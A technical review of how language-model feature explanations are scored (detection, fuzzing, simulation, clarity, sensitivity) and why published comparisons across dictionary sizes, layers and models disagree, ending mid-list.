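# Comparing the quality of feature explanations across models, layers and dictionary sizes

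## How feature explanations are written and scored

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the intermediate numbers represent. A common approach is to split these numbers into "features" and have a second language model write a short explanation of each one, such as "third-person feminine pronouns". The explanation score measures how well that explanation predicts where the feature is active. Researchers average these scores over hundreds or thousands of features and use the averages to conclude that one layer, model or collection of features is more interpretable than another.

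*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic runs production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The company's interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Some such tools, including the one introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), do not use a list of features. But anyone who relies on a written description of internal activity needs a way to tell a better description from a worse one.

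### Features and dictionaries

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers, the activations, for every token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, that vector has 2,304 entries. The individual units of a network are awkward to study because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features out of many. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give the basic form in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs:

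$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

Here x is the activation vector, h is the list of features, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from h. The W's and b's are weights adjusted during training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss grows with the reconstruction error and the second with the total activity in h, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term drives most entries of h to zero. Each entry of h is one feature, which fires on a token when its value there is above zero. Together the features form a dictionary, and the number of features is the dictionary size. Some papers say "latent" for feature and "width" for dictionary size. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Researchers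 usually aim for 20 to 200 active features per token.

A dictionary belongs to one layer of one model, because training fits its weights to that layer's activations. Feature 209 at layer 8 is unrelated to feature 209 at layer 9. Training a larger dictionary on the same layer also changes what the individual features represent, rather than only adding new ones. Karvonen and colleagues describe one such effect, feature absorption. A dictionary with a feature for India may end up with an "Asia" feature that does not activate on India, because training penalizes two active features more than one. The average scores of a small and a large dictionary therefore describe different populations of features.

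### One feature through the pipeline

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe the open-source pipeline they built, which much later work follows. One of their examples, feature 209 in a dictionary of about 131,000 features trained on layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, shows how the pipeline works.

They first collected activations by running the model over 10 million tokens of a public training corpus and recording where each feature fired and how strongly. On average, 30% of the features at each layer of this dictionary fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. On a different corpus, closer to the dictionary's own training data, those shares fell to 15% and 1%, so the choice of text determines which features can be scored.

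The explainer, the language model that writes the explanation, gets 40 passages of 32 tokens on which the feature fires. These can be the passages where it fires most strongly or a sample from the whole range of its activity. The prompt contains the passages, with the firing tokens between double angle brackets and their strengths listed after each passage, and a request for a short description of what they have in common. The explainer was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

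The two ways of choosing passages produced different explanations of feature 209. The explainer used the strongest passages to describe the feature as representing a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. It wrote a longer and odder description from the wider sample, covering buffers, zones and cushions but also "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy.

In the last step, a scorer, also a language model, receives the explanation and a new set of passages without the activations, and must identify where the feature fires. On fuzzing and detection, two of the tasks defined below, the odd explanation scored 0.95 and 0.93, while the tidy explanation of the same feature scored 0.80 and 0.74. The result was reversed for another feature, at layer 32, which fires on talk of food and leftovers. The explanation written from the wide sample scored 0.57 and 0.54,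 while the one written from the strongest passages scored 0.89 on both tasks.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The practice began with neurons, the built-in units of a network, before SAEs became common. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 explained each neuron of the much older GPT-2, and GPT-4 then acted as scorer in a task called simulation: given only the explanation, predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the simulated ones s over all the tokens t in the test text:

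$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

In an invented six-token example, "The treaty left a buffer zone", the buffer feature has true activations 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 4. If the scorer predicts 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, the correlation is 0.93. If it also predicts 6 on "treaty", the correlation drops to 0.65. Halving every prediction would not change the correlation, because it ignores scale. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match up to scale, and an uninformative explanation should score near 0.

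According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, the method covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the explanations scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. The scores also depended on the test text. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their class notes *Automated Interpretability* that neurons fire too rarely for random text to give a representative sample of their activity. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix the passages of strongest activity with random ones and look more encouraging. The notes also include an early sign that the choice of unit affects the score. At layer 10 the average neuron had a top-and-random score of 0.147, while directions the researchers had optimised to be explainable averaged 0.718.

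Simulation is expensive, and Paulo and colleagues doubted that it suits SAE features. An SAE feature is zero on nearly every token, so most of its variation lies in whether it fires at all. They argued that an explanation should therefore work as a classifier that separates text where the feature fires from the rest. Two of the scores they introduced, detection and fuzzing, test explanations this way. They estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 with detection and $676 with fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 if the scorer can process a whole passage at once and $18,700 if it has to go token by token.

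In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and answers yes or no for each: does the feature fire somewhere in it? The natural summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on firing passages and the accuracy on non-firing passages:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{firing passages judged correctly}}{\text{all firing passages}} + \frac{\text{non-firing passages judged correctly}}{\text{all non-firing passages}}\right)$$

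Suppose the buffer feature fires in four of ten passages. The scorer finds three of the four and wrongly picks one of the other six. Its balanced accuracy is (3/4 + 5/6)/2, or 0.79. A scorer that always answers "no" gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as chance, but a plain accuracy of 0.6. Paulo and colleagues used 100 firing and 100 non-firing passages per feature, so the two measures are equal in their study.

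Fuzzing works at the level of tokens. Each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are right. Suppose three passages are marked correctly and three are marked on tokens where the feature is inactive. A scorer that accepts all three correct passages and rejects two of the three incorrect ones gets (3/3 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83.

The same explanation can score very differently on these tasks. One feature in the study fires on linking verbs such as "is", and its explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. The scorer could tell whether a marked word was a linking verb, but these verbs occur in almost any sentence, so the explanation was little help in picking out whole passages. An explanation about web links with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to say which part of the link activates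 the feature. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Correlation with human ratings of 81 explanations was highest for fuzzing, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. A score of 0.7 on detection therefore doesn't mean the same thing as 0.7 on simulation.

The wording of the prompt also leaves room for judgement. The prompts of Paulo and colleagues include a worked example whose explanation concerns American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". Its answer for detection accepts a passage about tackles and a guard but rejects one about a defensive end. The rule behind these choices is unclear, though they may record where a real feature fired. A scorer that picks up the leniency will label borderline passages differently from one that does not.

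### What current tools compute

SAEBench uses a variant of detection. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini serves as both explainer and scorer, for 1,000 features per dictionary, leaving out any that never fire. Each feature gets a test of fourteen passages: ten random ones, two where it fires most strongly, and two drawn with probability proportional to its activation. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), who applied the benchmark to 90 SAEs in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give a formula for the score of one feature that amounts to

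$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{passages judged correctly}}{\text{all passages in the test}}$$

A passage counts as judged correctly when the scorer's answer matches whether the feature fires there. Wang and colleagues call this "average precision", but the formula is plain accuracy. Plain accuracy can differ from balanced accuracy here because the ten random passages outnumber the other four. If the feature fires in none of the random passages, a scorer that answers "no" every time gets 10/14, or 0.71, while its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

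The task names have also changed meaning. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire returned to studying neurons, in a recent Qwen model, and reported 95% accuracy at telling passages where a neuron fires from random text. Their "simulation" score of 73% measures repair, not correlation. They disabled a neuron, put simulated activity in its place, and measured how much of the damage this repaired, as a share of the most that any repair could achieve. This is closer to what Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard of the original OpenAI work, which also replaced a neuron's activity with the simulated version. Its inventors mostly abandoned that method because it took too many resources.

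### What an average score depends on

When a study reports that a dictionary scores 0.80, the number has the form

$$\bar{Y} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y(i, e, s, t)$$

where i runs over the n features in the sample, e is the explainer, s is the scorer and t is the test, meaning both the task and the passages. Only the features come from the dictionary. Paulo and colleagues varied the other ingredients, and their median scores moved as follows.

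| Choice | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer gets only the strongest passages / passages from the whole range | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| Explainer gets 10 / 40 passages | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.74 |
| Explainer is Llama 8B / Llama 70B | 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.74 |
| Scorer is Llama 8B / Llama 70B | 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.74 |

The published figures for the 8B model in the last two rows are identical, including the quartiles. This may be a copying error, so the separate effects of a weaker explainer and a weaker scorer are less certain than they appear in the table. Still, every row shows a shift of 0.02 to 0.06 that is not due to the dictionary.

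If one study reports a score of 0.80 for its dictionary and another reports 0.75, the two numbers could describe identical performance measured in different ways. A scorer that recognises 63% of firing passages and 87% of non-firing ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.75, but its plain accuracy is 0.80 on SAEBench's mix of ten non-firing and four firing passages. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of this size if the samples are large. The middle half of the fuzzing scores in the standard set-up runs from 0.67 to 0.86, which implies a standard error of somewhat under 0.01 for the mean score of a random sample of 500 features.

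Converting one formula into the other would fix that mismatch, but it requires the two accuracies separately. It would not correct for a stronger explainer in one study, a sample that left out rarer features, or a difference between the dictionaries in feature density (the fraction of tokens on which a feature fires), which can change a score by itself. In a March 2025 update to the SAEBench web page, Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of the benchmark's metrics are meant for comparing different SAEs on the same model. Examination boards face a similar problem when pupils sit different papers under different markers. One method they use is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates question difficulty and pupil ability together.

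## What published comparisons across layers, sizes and models report

Published results conflict on whether larger dictionaries have more interpretable features. One study found no difference, another found that scores rise with size, and a third found that scores fall. The evidence on layers is just as mixed, and the ranking of two models can change when researchers use a different type of dictionary.

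### Dictionary size

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made one of the earliest comparisons in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, using Pythia-70M, a very small open model with six layers and 512 activations per token at each layer. Their dictionaries had from 256 to about 4,100 features, or half to eight times the number of activations. GPT-4 wrote the explanations and GPT-3.5 scored them by simulation, on five passages where the feature fired strongly and five random ones. Average scores were similar at every dictionary size. Cunningham and colleagues saw this as a point in favor of large dictionaries, which capture more of the activations with features that are about as easy to explain.

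Paulo and colleagues found that larger dictionaries score higher. On Gemma 2 9B, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 for the dictionary of 131,000 features and 0.73 for the one of 16,000. The detection scores were 0.74 and 0.70. The distributions overlap almost entirely, with the middle half of the fuzzing scores running from 0.67 to 0.86 in the large dictionary and from 0.63 to 0.83 in the small one. If each median was computed from about 500 features, as in their other experiments, the gaps are still two to three times their standard error, so they are probably not just sampling noise.

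The opposite result comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, who introduced four new measures of how well a feature matches its explanation. Clarity tests whether the explanation is precise enough to produce text that activates the feature. A language model writes passages to fit the explanation, and the researchers compare the feature's activity on them with its activity on ordinary sentences:

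$$\text{clarity} = |2A - 1|$$

Here A is the probability that a synthetic passage activates the feature more strongly than an ordinary sentence does, with ties counted as half. Suppose a feature fires on 60% of the synthetic passages and on no ordinary sentences. Then A is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and clarity is 0.6. For a feature that rarely fires on ordinary sentences, clarity is roughly the share of synthetic passages that activate it.

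The other three measures do not need synthetic passages. For responsiveness, a language model rates how clearly natural sentences express the concept in the explanation. The researchers drop the ambiguous sentences and apply the same formula to the rest. Purity uses the same ratings but is lower when a feature fires strongly on sentences that do not express the concept. Faithfulness measures the feature's effect on output. The researchers amplify or reverse the feature while the model writes, then measure how much more often the text expresses the concept, as a share of the largest possible increase.

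Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rate 1,000 random features from each of two dictionaries at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, one with 16,000 features and one with 65,000. The larger dictionary scored worse on all four measures. It also scored worse on all four when they used existing explanations from Neuronpedia, a public library of features, with a clarity of 0.29 compared with 0.43 for the smaller dictionary. They suggest that a larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, which makes it harder for the explainer to name the exact concept.

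These results don't necessarily contradict those of Paulo and colleagues, because the two groups ran different tests. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran both sets of tests in one pipeline in *Semantic Regexes*. The paper is mainly about a structured language for writing explanations, but they also scored ordinary explanations for dictionaries of the same two sizes on Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 100 features per layer and used GPT-4o mini to write and score the explanations. The table shows scores for the 16,000-feature dictionaries, then for the 65,000-feature ones.

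| Measure | Puri and colleagues, layer 20 | Boggust and colleagues, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | – | 0.86 / 0.85 |
| Fuzzing | – | 0.86 / 0.85 |
| Responsiveness | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
| Purity | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Clarity | 0.57 / 0.46 | 0.59 / 0.45 |
| Faithfulness | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.49 / 0.40 |

Quadrupling the dictionary size barely lowers detection and fuzzing scores but lowers clarity a lot, even when all three metrics score the same features and explanations. A researcher's conclusion about size therefore depends on which metrics they run. The format of the explainer's evidence also affects detection more than size does. When Boggust and colleagues used an older prompt that lists each token with its activation, detection on the smaller dictionary was 0.78 instead of 0.86.

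An example from Puri and colleagues shows how clarity can fall while the other scores stay high. One feature fires on the idiom of having something "under someone's belt", but its explanation is just "belt". The explanation scores well on natural text, because sentences with the idiom contain the word and random sentences almost never do. But a model asked to write about belts will mostly produce sentences about clothing, which the feature doesn't fire on. If larger dictionaries have more features this narrow, clarity will fall as size increases, while detection scores may barely change.

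### Feature sensitivity

A low score can reflect a problem with the feature rather than its explanation. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably a feature fires on text similar to the text that activates it. They gave GPT-4.1 mini fifteen passages that activate a feature, with no explanation of the feature, and asked for similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of ten new passages that activate it.

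They applied this to Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, at layer 12 of the 2B model. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of a million. The decline remained when they reweighted the features so that every dictionary had the same mix of firing rates. Sensitivity also fell with size among smaller dictionaries of seven designs, on two models.

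Tian and colleagues checked whether the new passages were poor matches for the originals. They showed people 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature, and the judges rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples. The judges gave the same rating to 83% of genuine examples, so the features were failing to fire on text that looked right to people.

Sensitivity limits clarity, although it is not itself an explanation score. Even a perfect explanation gets low clarity if the feature doesn't fire on much of the text that fits it. The falls in clarity between 16,000 and 65,000 features could therefore come from worse explanations, less reliable features or both. Ordinary explanation scores do little to distinguish these causes. In one dictionary of a million features, Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between sensitivity and SAEBench's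 explanation score. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on the benchmark, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages. The benchmark takes its positive examples from text where the feature did fire, so it can rarely detect a feature that fails to fire when it should.

Some later papers state one side of this evidence as a general rule. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) cites FADE for the claim that larger dictionaries yield lower scores. Tian and colleagues cite SAEBench for the claim that greater width improves interpretability.

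### Features that never receive a score

All these averages leave out features that fire too rarely to test, and the cut-off varies. Cunningham and colleagues skipped features active in fewer than 20 of 50,000 passages of 64 tokens, or about one passage per 160,000 tokens. Tian and colleagues required 15 examples in 2 million tokens, or about one per 133,000. In one set of experiments, Paulo and colleagues required 200 firings in 10 million tokens, or one per 50,000. Their standard detection and fuzzing tests also require at least 100 passages in which the feature fires.

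A fixed cut-off on how often a feature must fire removes a larger share of a large dictionary than of a small one. In a 10-million-token sample, about 10% of the features in the 16,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B fired 200 times or fewer, compared with 30% in the 131,000-feature dictionary. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary learned more features specific to its training data. The share of rarely firing features was lower on text closer to that data, which supports their suggestion.

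Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter for the fuzzing gap of 0.03. Treat the two medians as averages over the 70% and 90% of features that pass the cut-off, and suppose the missing features in both dictionaries would average x. The averages over all features would then be

$$0.7 \times 0.76 + 0.3x \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1x$$

for the large and the small dictionary. They are equal when x is 0.625. If rare features would score lower than that, the small dictionary comes out ahead. If they would score 0.85, because many of them respond to a single name or phrase, the large dictionary's lead grows to about 0.045. Nobody can settle this from the published scores. About half of the missing features in the large dictionary never fired at all on that sample, so they could not have received a score of any kind.

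The features left out of scoring may also be the ones that justify a large dictionary. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, describe how even very large dictionaries miss rare concepts. They cite researchers at Anthropic who found features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops, and who estimated that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens might take a dictionary of a billion features. A researcher who enlarges a dictionary to find such concepts, but scores only the common features, learns little about how useful the extra features are.

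Tian and colleagues also dropped features that often failed to fire after they shortened the example passages. Together the two filters removed 51% of the sampled features at a dictionary size of 65,000 and 79% at a million, so the results for the largest dictionaries describe only about a fifth of their features. They acknowledge that this probably favours common and simple features.

An appendix table lists average sensitivity for the smaller dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B before and after the filter for shortened passages. Before filtering, the averages are 0.92 at 4,000 features, 0.88 at 16,000 and about 0.83 at 65,000. After filtering, all three are 0.98. If the after-filtering column is labelled correctly, the filter removed nearly all of the decline in these dictionaries. But the column may be mislabelled, because 0.98 is also the pass rate one would expect for the filter itself, and according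 to the paper's text the decline persists after filtering.

### Layers

Paulo and colleagues scored about 300 features at each layer they tested in the large Gemma 2 9B dictionaries. The earliest layers had the lowest fuzzing and detection scores, and after the first few layers the scores stayed level. The dictionaries at different layers also differed in the average number of active features per token, which ranges from 30 to 66 and jumps from 32 at layer 30 to 52 at layer 31.

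Other researchers often state the reverse, that later layers are harder to explain. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* cites FADE, by Puri and colleagues, for this, but their results don't show it. They tested neurons, not SAE features, at four layers of Gemma 2 2B. Clarity was 0.60 at layer 3, 0.44 at layer 12, 0.67 at layer 20 and 0.59 at layer 25. Responsiveness and purity also dipped at layer 12 and were highest at layer 20. Puri and colleagues examined 50 features by hand and confirmed that many neurons at layer 12 respond to several unrelated things. They also warn that tuning their method on layer 20 may have raised that layer's scores. Because they tested only four layers and may have favoured one, their results are weak evidence for a trend in either direction.

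Cunningham and colleagues provide better support for a decline with depth, though they measured the advantage of SAE features over directions from older statistical methods. In Pythia-70M, the SAE features had a clear advantage in the early layers. By layer 4 they were level with the best alternative, independent component analysis, and in the final layer they showed almost no improvement. This advantage can shrink without the SAE features becoming harder to explain.

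*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested several layers of DINO, a vision model, on photographs of birds, with Gemma 4 12B writing the explanations. Layers before the last one scored highest, and the paper concludes that earlier layers are more interpretable. Missing scores are a problem here too, because more scores were undefined in the earlier layers when the researchers scored the model's raw activations without an SAE.

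Features in later layers seem to be more complex. Boggust and colleagues generated explanations in their structured language for 1,000 features per layer. A feature that fires on one exact word needs a single component, while one that fires on a word only in political contexts needs more. The average number of components rose with depth in GPT-2 and in both Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, and more of the components referred to abstract categories. A complicated explanation can still predict a feature well, so this increase is consistent with either the flat scores that Paulo and colleagues reported or a decline in scores with depth.

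Some of the disagreement may arise because some tests measure a feature's input and others its output. Detection, fuzzing and simulation all concern the input. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score is only 0.6. They therefore devised a test that amplifies a feature while the model writes, then measures how much the resulting text helps a scorer guess the explanation. Later layers scored higher on this test, probably because they are closer to the output. Features with low fuzzing scores also tended to do slightly better on it. Puri and colleagues likewise found that faithfulness was highest at the last layer they tested and lowest at the first, although all the values for neurons were below 0.03. Fuzzing and tests of output can therefore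 rank layers differently even if both work perfectly.

### Models

Researchers have published scores for different models side by side, although the SAEBench team cautions that most of its metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) report one of the cleaner sets of scores in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. They trained SAEs on the outputs of feedforward layers in several small models. They also trained skip transcoders, which are dictionaries that learn to predict a feedforward layer's output from its input, with an extra direct path for the simple part of that relationship. Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored about 500 features from each dictionary.

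The comparison of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B used the same dictionary size (131,000), number of active features per token (32), training data and test for both models. The scores were as follows.

| Model | SAE: fuzzing / detection | Skip transcoder: fuzzing / detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.772 / 0.717 | 0.857 / 0.794 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.805 / 0.758 | 0.846 / 0.796 |

With SAEs, Gemma scores 0.033 higher than Llama on fuzzing and 0.041 higher on detection. With skip transcoders, Llama is slightly ahead on fuzzing and the two are level on detection. Llama's small lead could be chance, but Gemma's clear advantage is gone, so the SAE scores can't depend on the model alone.

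The earlier results of Paulo and colleagues contain a larger reversal. SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B had a median fuzzing score of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for Gemma 2 9B. When they scored neurons, keeping only the 32 most active on each token, Gemma had 0.62 and Llama 0.55. The Llama SAEs may have had an advantage because the researchers collected activations from the corpus they had trained those SAEs on, whereas Google had trained the Gemma SAEs on other data. The size of the Llama dictionaries is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 262,000 features in one place and 65,000 in another.

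In results from Boggust and colleagues, how GPT-2 features compare with those from the smaller Gemma 2 2B dictionary depends on the task. Both sets averaged 0.86 on detection, but GPT-2's had a clarity of 0.70 and Gemma's 0.59. The GPT-2 dictionary is 1.5 times as large, and the two models' example passages came from different corpora, so the gap in clarity may have little to do with the models.

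### Design differences behind the disagreements

The studies of dictionary size cover different ranges, and scores could rise over one range and fall over another. Cunningham and colleagues stopped at about 4,100 features, Paulo and colleagues went from 16,000 to 131,000 on a much larger model, and Tian and colleagues went from 65,000 to a million in their main experiment. The two studies that compared the same sizes on the same model, by Puri and colleagues and by Boggust and colleagues, agree on whether each of the four measures they share rises or falls with dictionary size. But faithfulness for the smaller dictionary is 0.17 in one and 0.49 in the other, even though Boggust and colleagues took the measure from Puri and colleagues' FADE.

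Researchers also rarely change dictionary size alone. In the comparison by Puri and colleagues, the smaller dictionary has 71 active features per token and the larger one has 114. When Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose doubled the number of active features on Pythia-160M from 32 to 64 without changing the dictionary size, the fuzzing score fell from 0.746 to 0.718. The extra active features could therefore explain some of the decline in FADE scores. They could also have the opposite effect, since Tian and colleagues found that dictionaries with more active features per token are more sensitive, which should improve clarity.

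The two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries are closer in this respect, averaging 39 and 43 active features per token across the layers. But that means the average feature in the larger dictionary fires much less often, on about 0.03% of tokens instead of 0.24%, which could also affect the scores.

The choice of test passages also matters. Paulo and colleagues drew ten firing passages from each tenth of a feature's activity range. They found that explanations were less accurate on passages where the feature fired weakly, especially if the explainer saw only the strongest ones. Cunningham and colleagues used strongly firing passages for half of their test, which would hide some of that loss. The definition of firing varies too. Wang and colleagues write that SAEBench counts a passage as firing only if the activation exceeds 1% of the highest value seen in the strongest passages. *Scoring Explanations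 Without Reading Them* (2026) raises a more basic problem, that the way researchers pick test passages can let a rule get the answers right without using the explanation.

Sample size limits some comparisons more than others. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of 100 features per dictionary. If those scores vary about as much as the detection scores from Boggust and colleagues, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so a gap the size of the one between the two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries would be hard to tell from chance.

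None of these averages accounts for how much of the model's activity a dictionary captures. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reanalysed SAEBench results and found that completeness was negatively correlated with the tendency of features to represent a single concept (−0.66 overall and −0.88 among dictionaries of 4,000 features). A small dictionary can therefore get a good average score by leaving out the difficult parts of the activations, while a larger one with the same average may explain more of the model.

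## Why a feature's firing rate changes its score

Two dictionaries with equally good explanations can get different scores because the features of one fire more rarely. Feature density, the fraction of tokens on which a feature fires, usually falls as a dictionary grows. Low density makes some tests easier and others harder, so part of a published score gap between dictionaries may come from the test.

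### Density and dictionary size

The average density of a dictionary's features follows from two numbers that researchers usually report. Take a text of T tokens and count every firing of every feature. Counting token by token gives T times the average number of active features per token, written L₀. Counting feature by feature gives T times the sum of the densities dᵢ. The two totals must agree, so for a dictionary of n features

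$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i = \frac{L_0}{n}$$

Paulo and colleagues list the average number of active features for each dictionary they used. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B it is 36 for the smaller dictionary and 34 for the larger one, which gives mean densities of

$$\frac{36}{16{,}384} = 0.22\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{34}{131{,}072} = 0.026\%$$

In a sample of 10 million tokens, the average feature would fire about 22,000 times in the smaller dictionary and 2,600 times in the larger one.

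Most features fire less often than the mean, because a few very common ones raise it. In the larger dictionaries, 30% of features fired no more than 200 times in such a sample, so their density is less than a tenth of the mean. Dead features, the 15% that never fired, lower the mean only slightly. Excluding them raises it from 0.026% to about 0.03%.

Mean density depends as much on the number of active features per token as on dictionary size. In the comparison by Puri and colleagues, the larger dictionary had four times as many features but more of them active per token, so mean density fell by a factor of only 2.5, from 0.43% to 0.17%. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that allowing more active features raises densities and narrows their range. Two dictionaries can therefore differ in the spread of their densities as well as the mean.

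The same identity applies to comparisons between models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models of many sizes. Each dictionary had 32 active features per token and 64 times as many features as the model has activations per token. For a model with d activations, the mean density is therefore 32/(64d), or 1/(2d), which is 0.098% for the smallest model (d = 512) and 0.012% for the largest (d = 4,096).

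Heap and colleagues found that fuzzing scores rose with model size, in both trained and randomly initialised models. They speculate that features become more specific as dictionaries grow, which makes the classification task easier. This is plausible, since density fell eightfold over the same range, but the trend alone can't separate the effect of density from that of model size. They also trained dictionaries of 16 to 128 times the model's width on Pythia-160M alone. Comparing scores across these dictionaries would be a better test, because density changes eightfold while the model stays the same.

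### Easy negatives

A detection test needs negatives, which are passages where the feature does not fire. Researchers usually draw them at random, and a random passage is almost never similar to the text that activates a rare feature.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". OpenAI's original method gave a high score to an explanation that covers every "stop". Gao and colleagues say the method depends too much on recall, the share of firing examples that the explanation covers. They warn that this failure gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become sparser and more specific.

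The error can be large. Suppose a feature fires on "can't stop", which appears in 1 passage in 100,000, while "stop" appears in 1 in 1,000. The test has 100 firing passages and 100 random negatives, and the explanation is just "stop". A scorer that applies this explanation perfectly accepts all the firing passages. It wrongly accepts a negative only if it contains "stop", and there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 does. The expected balanced accuracy is 0.9995. But in ordinary text, only 1 in 100 passages containing "stop" activates the feature, so the explanation's precision (the share of its matches that are right) is 1%.

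The general case shows what density contributes. Let the feature fire in a fraction p of passages, and let the explanation match all of these plus some others, c times as many passages in total. With a perfect scorer,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{(c-1)\,p}{2(1-p)}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{c}$$

An explanation that is twice as broad as it should be has a precision of 0.5 at every firing rate. Its balanced accuracy is 0.94 if the feature fires in 10% of passages, 0.995 at 1% and 0.99995 at 0.01%. The loss in balanced accuracy shrinks in proportion to the firing rate, so a very loose explanation of a rare feature can still score close to 1.

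This effect could be large enough to matter in published comparisons. If a feature's firings were scattered independently, then at the mean densities for layer 20 it would fire in about 7% of 32-token passages in the smaller Gemma dictionary and 0.8% in the larger one. An explanation twice as broad as it should be would then score 0.96 in the smaller dictionary and 0.996 in the larger. This difference of about 0.03 is close to the 0.04 gap between the two dictionaries' median detection scores. Real firings cluster and most features are rarer than the mean, so the true difference is probably smaller. It would be larger for explanations that are broader still.

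The gap in fuzzing scores is harder to explain this way. The scorer judges marked tokens, and the chance that a randomly marked token fits a rare concept is tiny in both dictionaries. An explanation twice as broad as it should be would lower the score by about 0.001 in the smaller dictionary and by less in the larger. Explanations would have to be far broader to produce the published gap of 0.03. Density may still affect fuzzing in another way, because scores on Pythia-160M fell by 0.028 when Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose doubled the number of active features, which also doubles the mean density. That change also alters what the features represent, so the scores may have fallen for reasons unrelated to the test.

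In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked 18 metrics for this weakness. Their "extra labels" test starts with correct labels for when a concept is present, adds random extra labels until there are twice as many, and checks whether the score falls by more than 0.001. By the formula above, balanced accuracy falls by less than that when p is below about 0.2%, roughly the average token density in the smaller Gemma dictionary.

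They ran the test on units from vision and language models. Balanced accuracy fell for only 54% of the units and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for 59%. AUROC is the probability that the scorer rates a random firing example above a random non-firing one, with 0.5 as chance. Nine metrics fell for more than 99% of the units. Four of the nine failed a companion test, which removes half of the correct labels and checks for the same drop, because they favour explanations that are too specific. The other five passed both tests. One of them, cosine similarity, is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. The remaining four are:

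- correlation on uniformly sampled inputs
- the F1 score, which combines precision and recall
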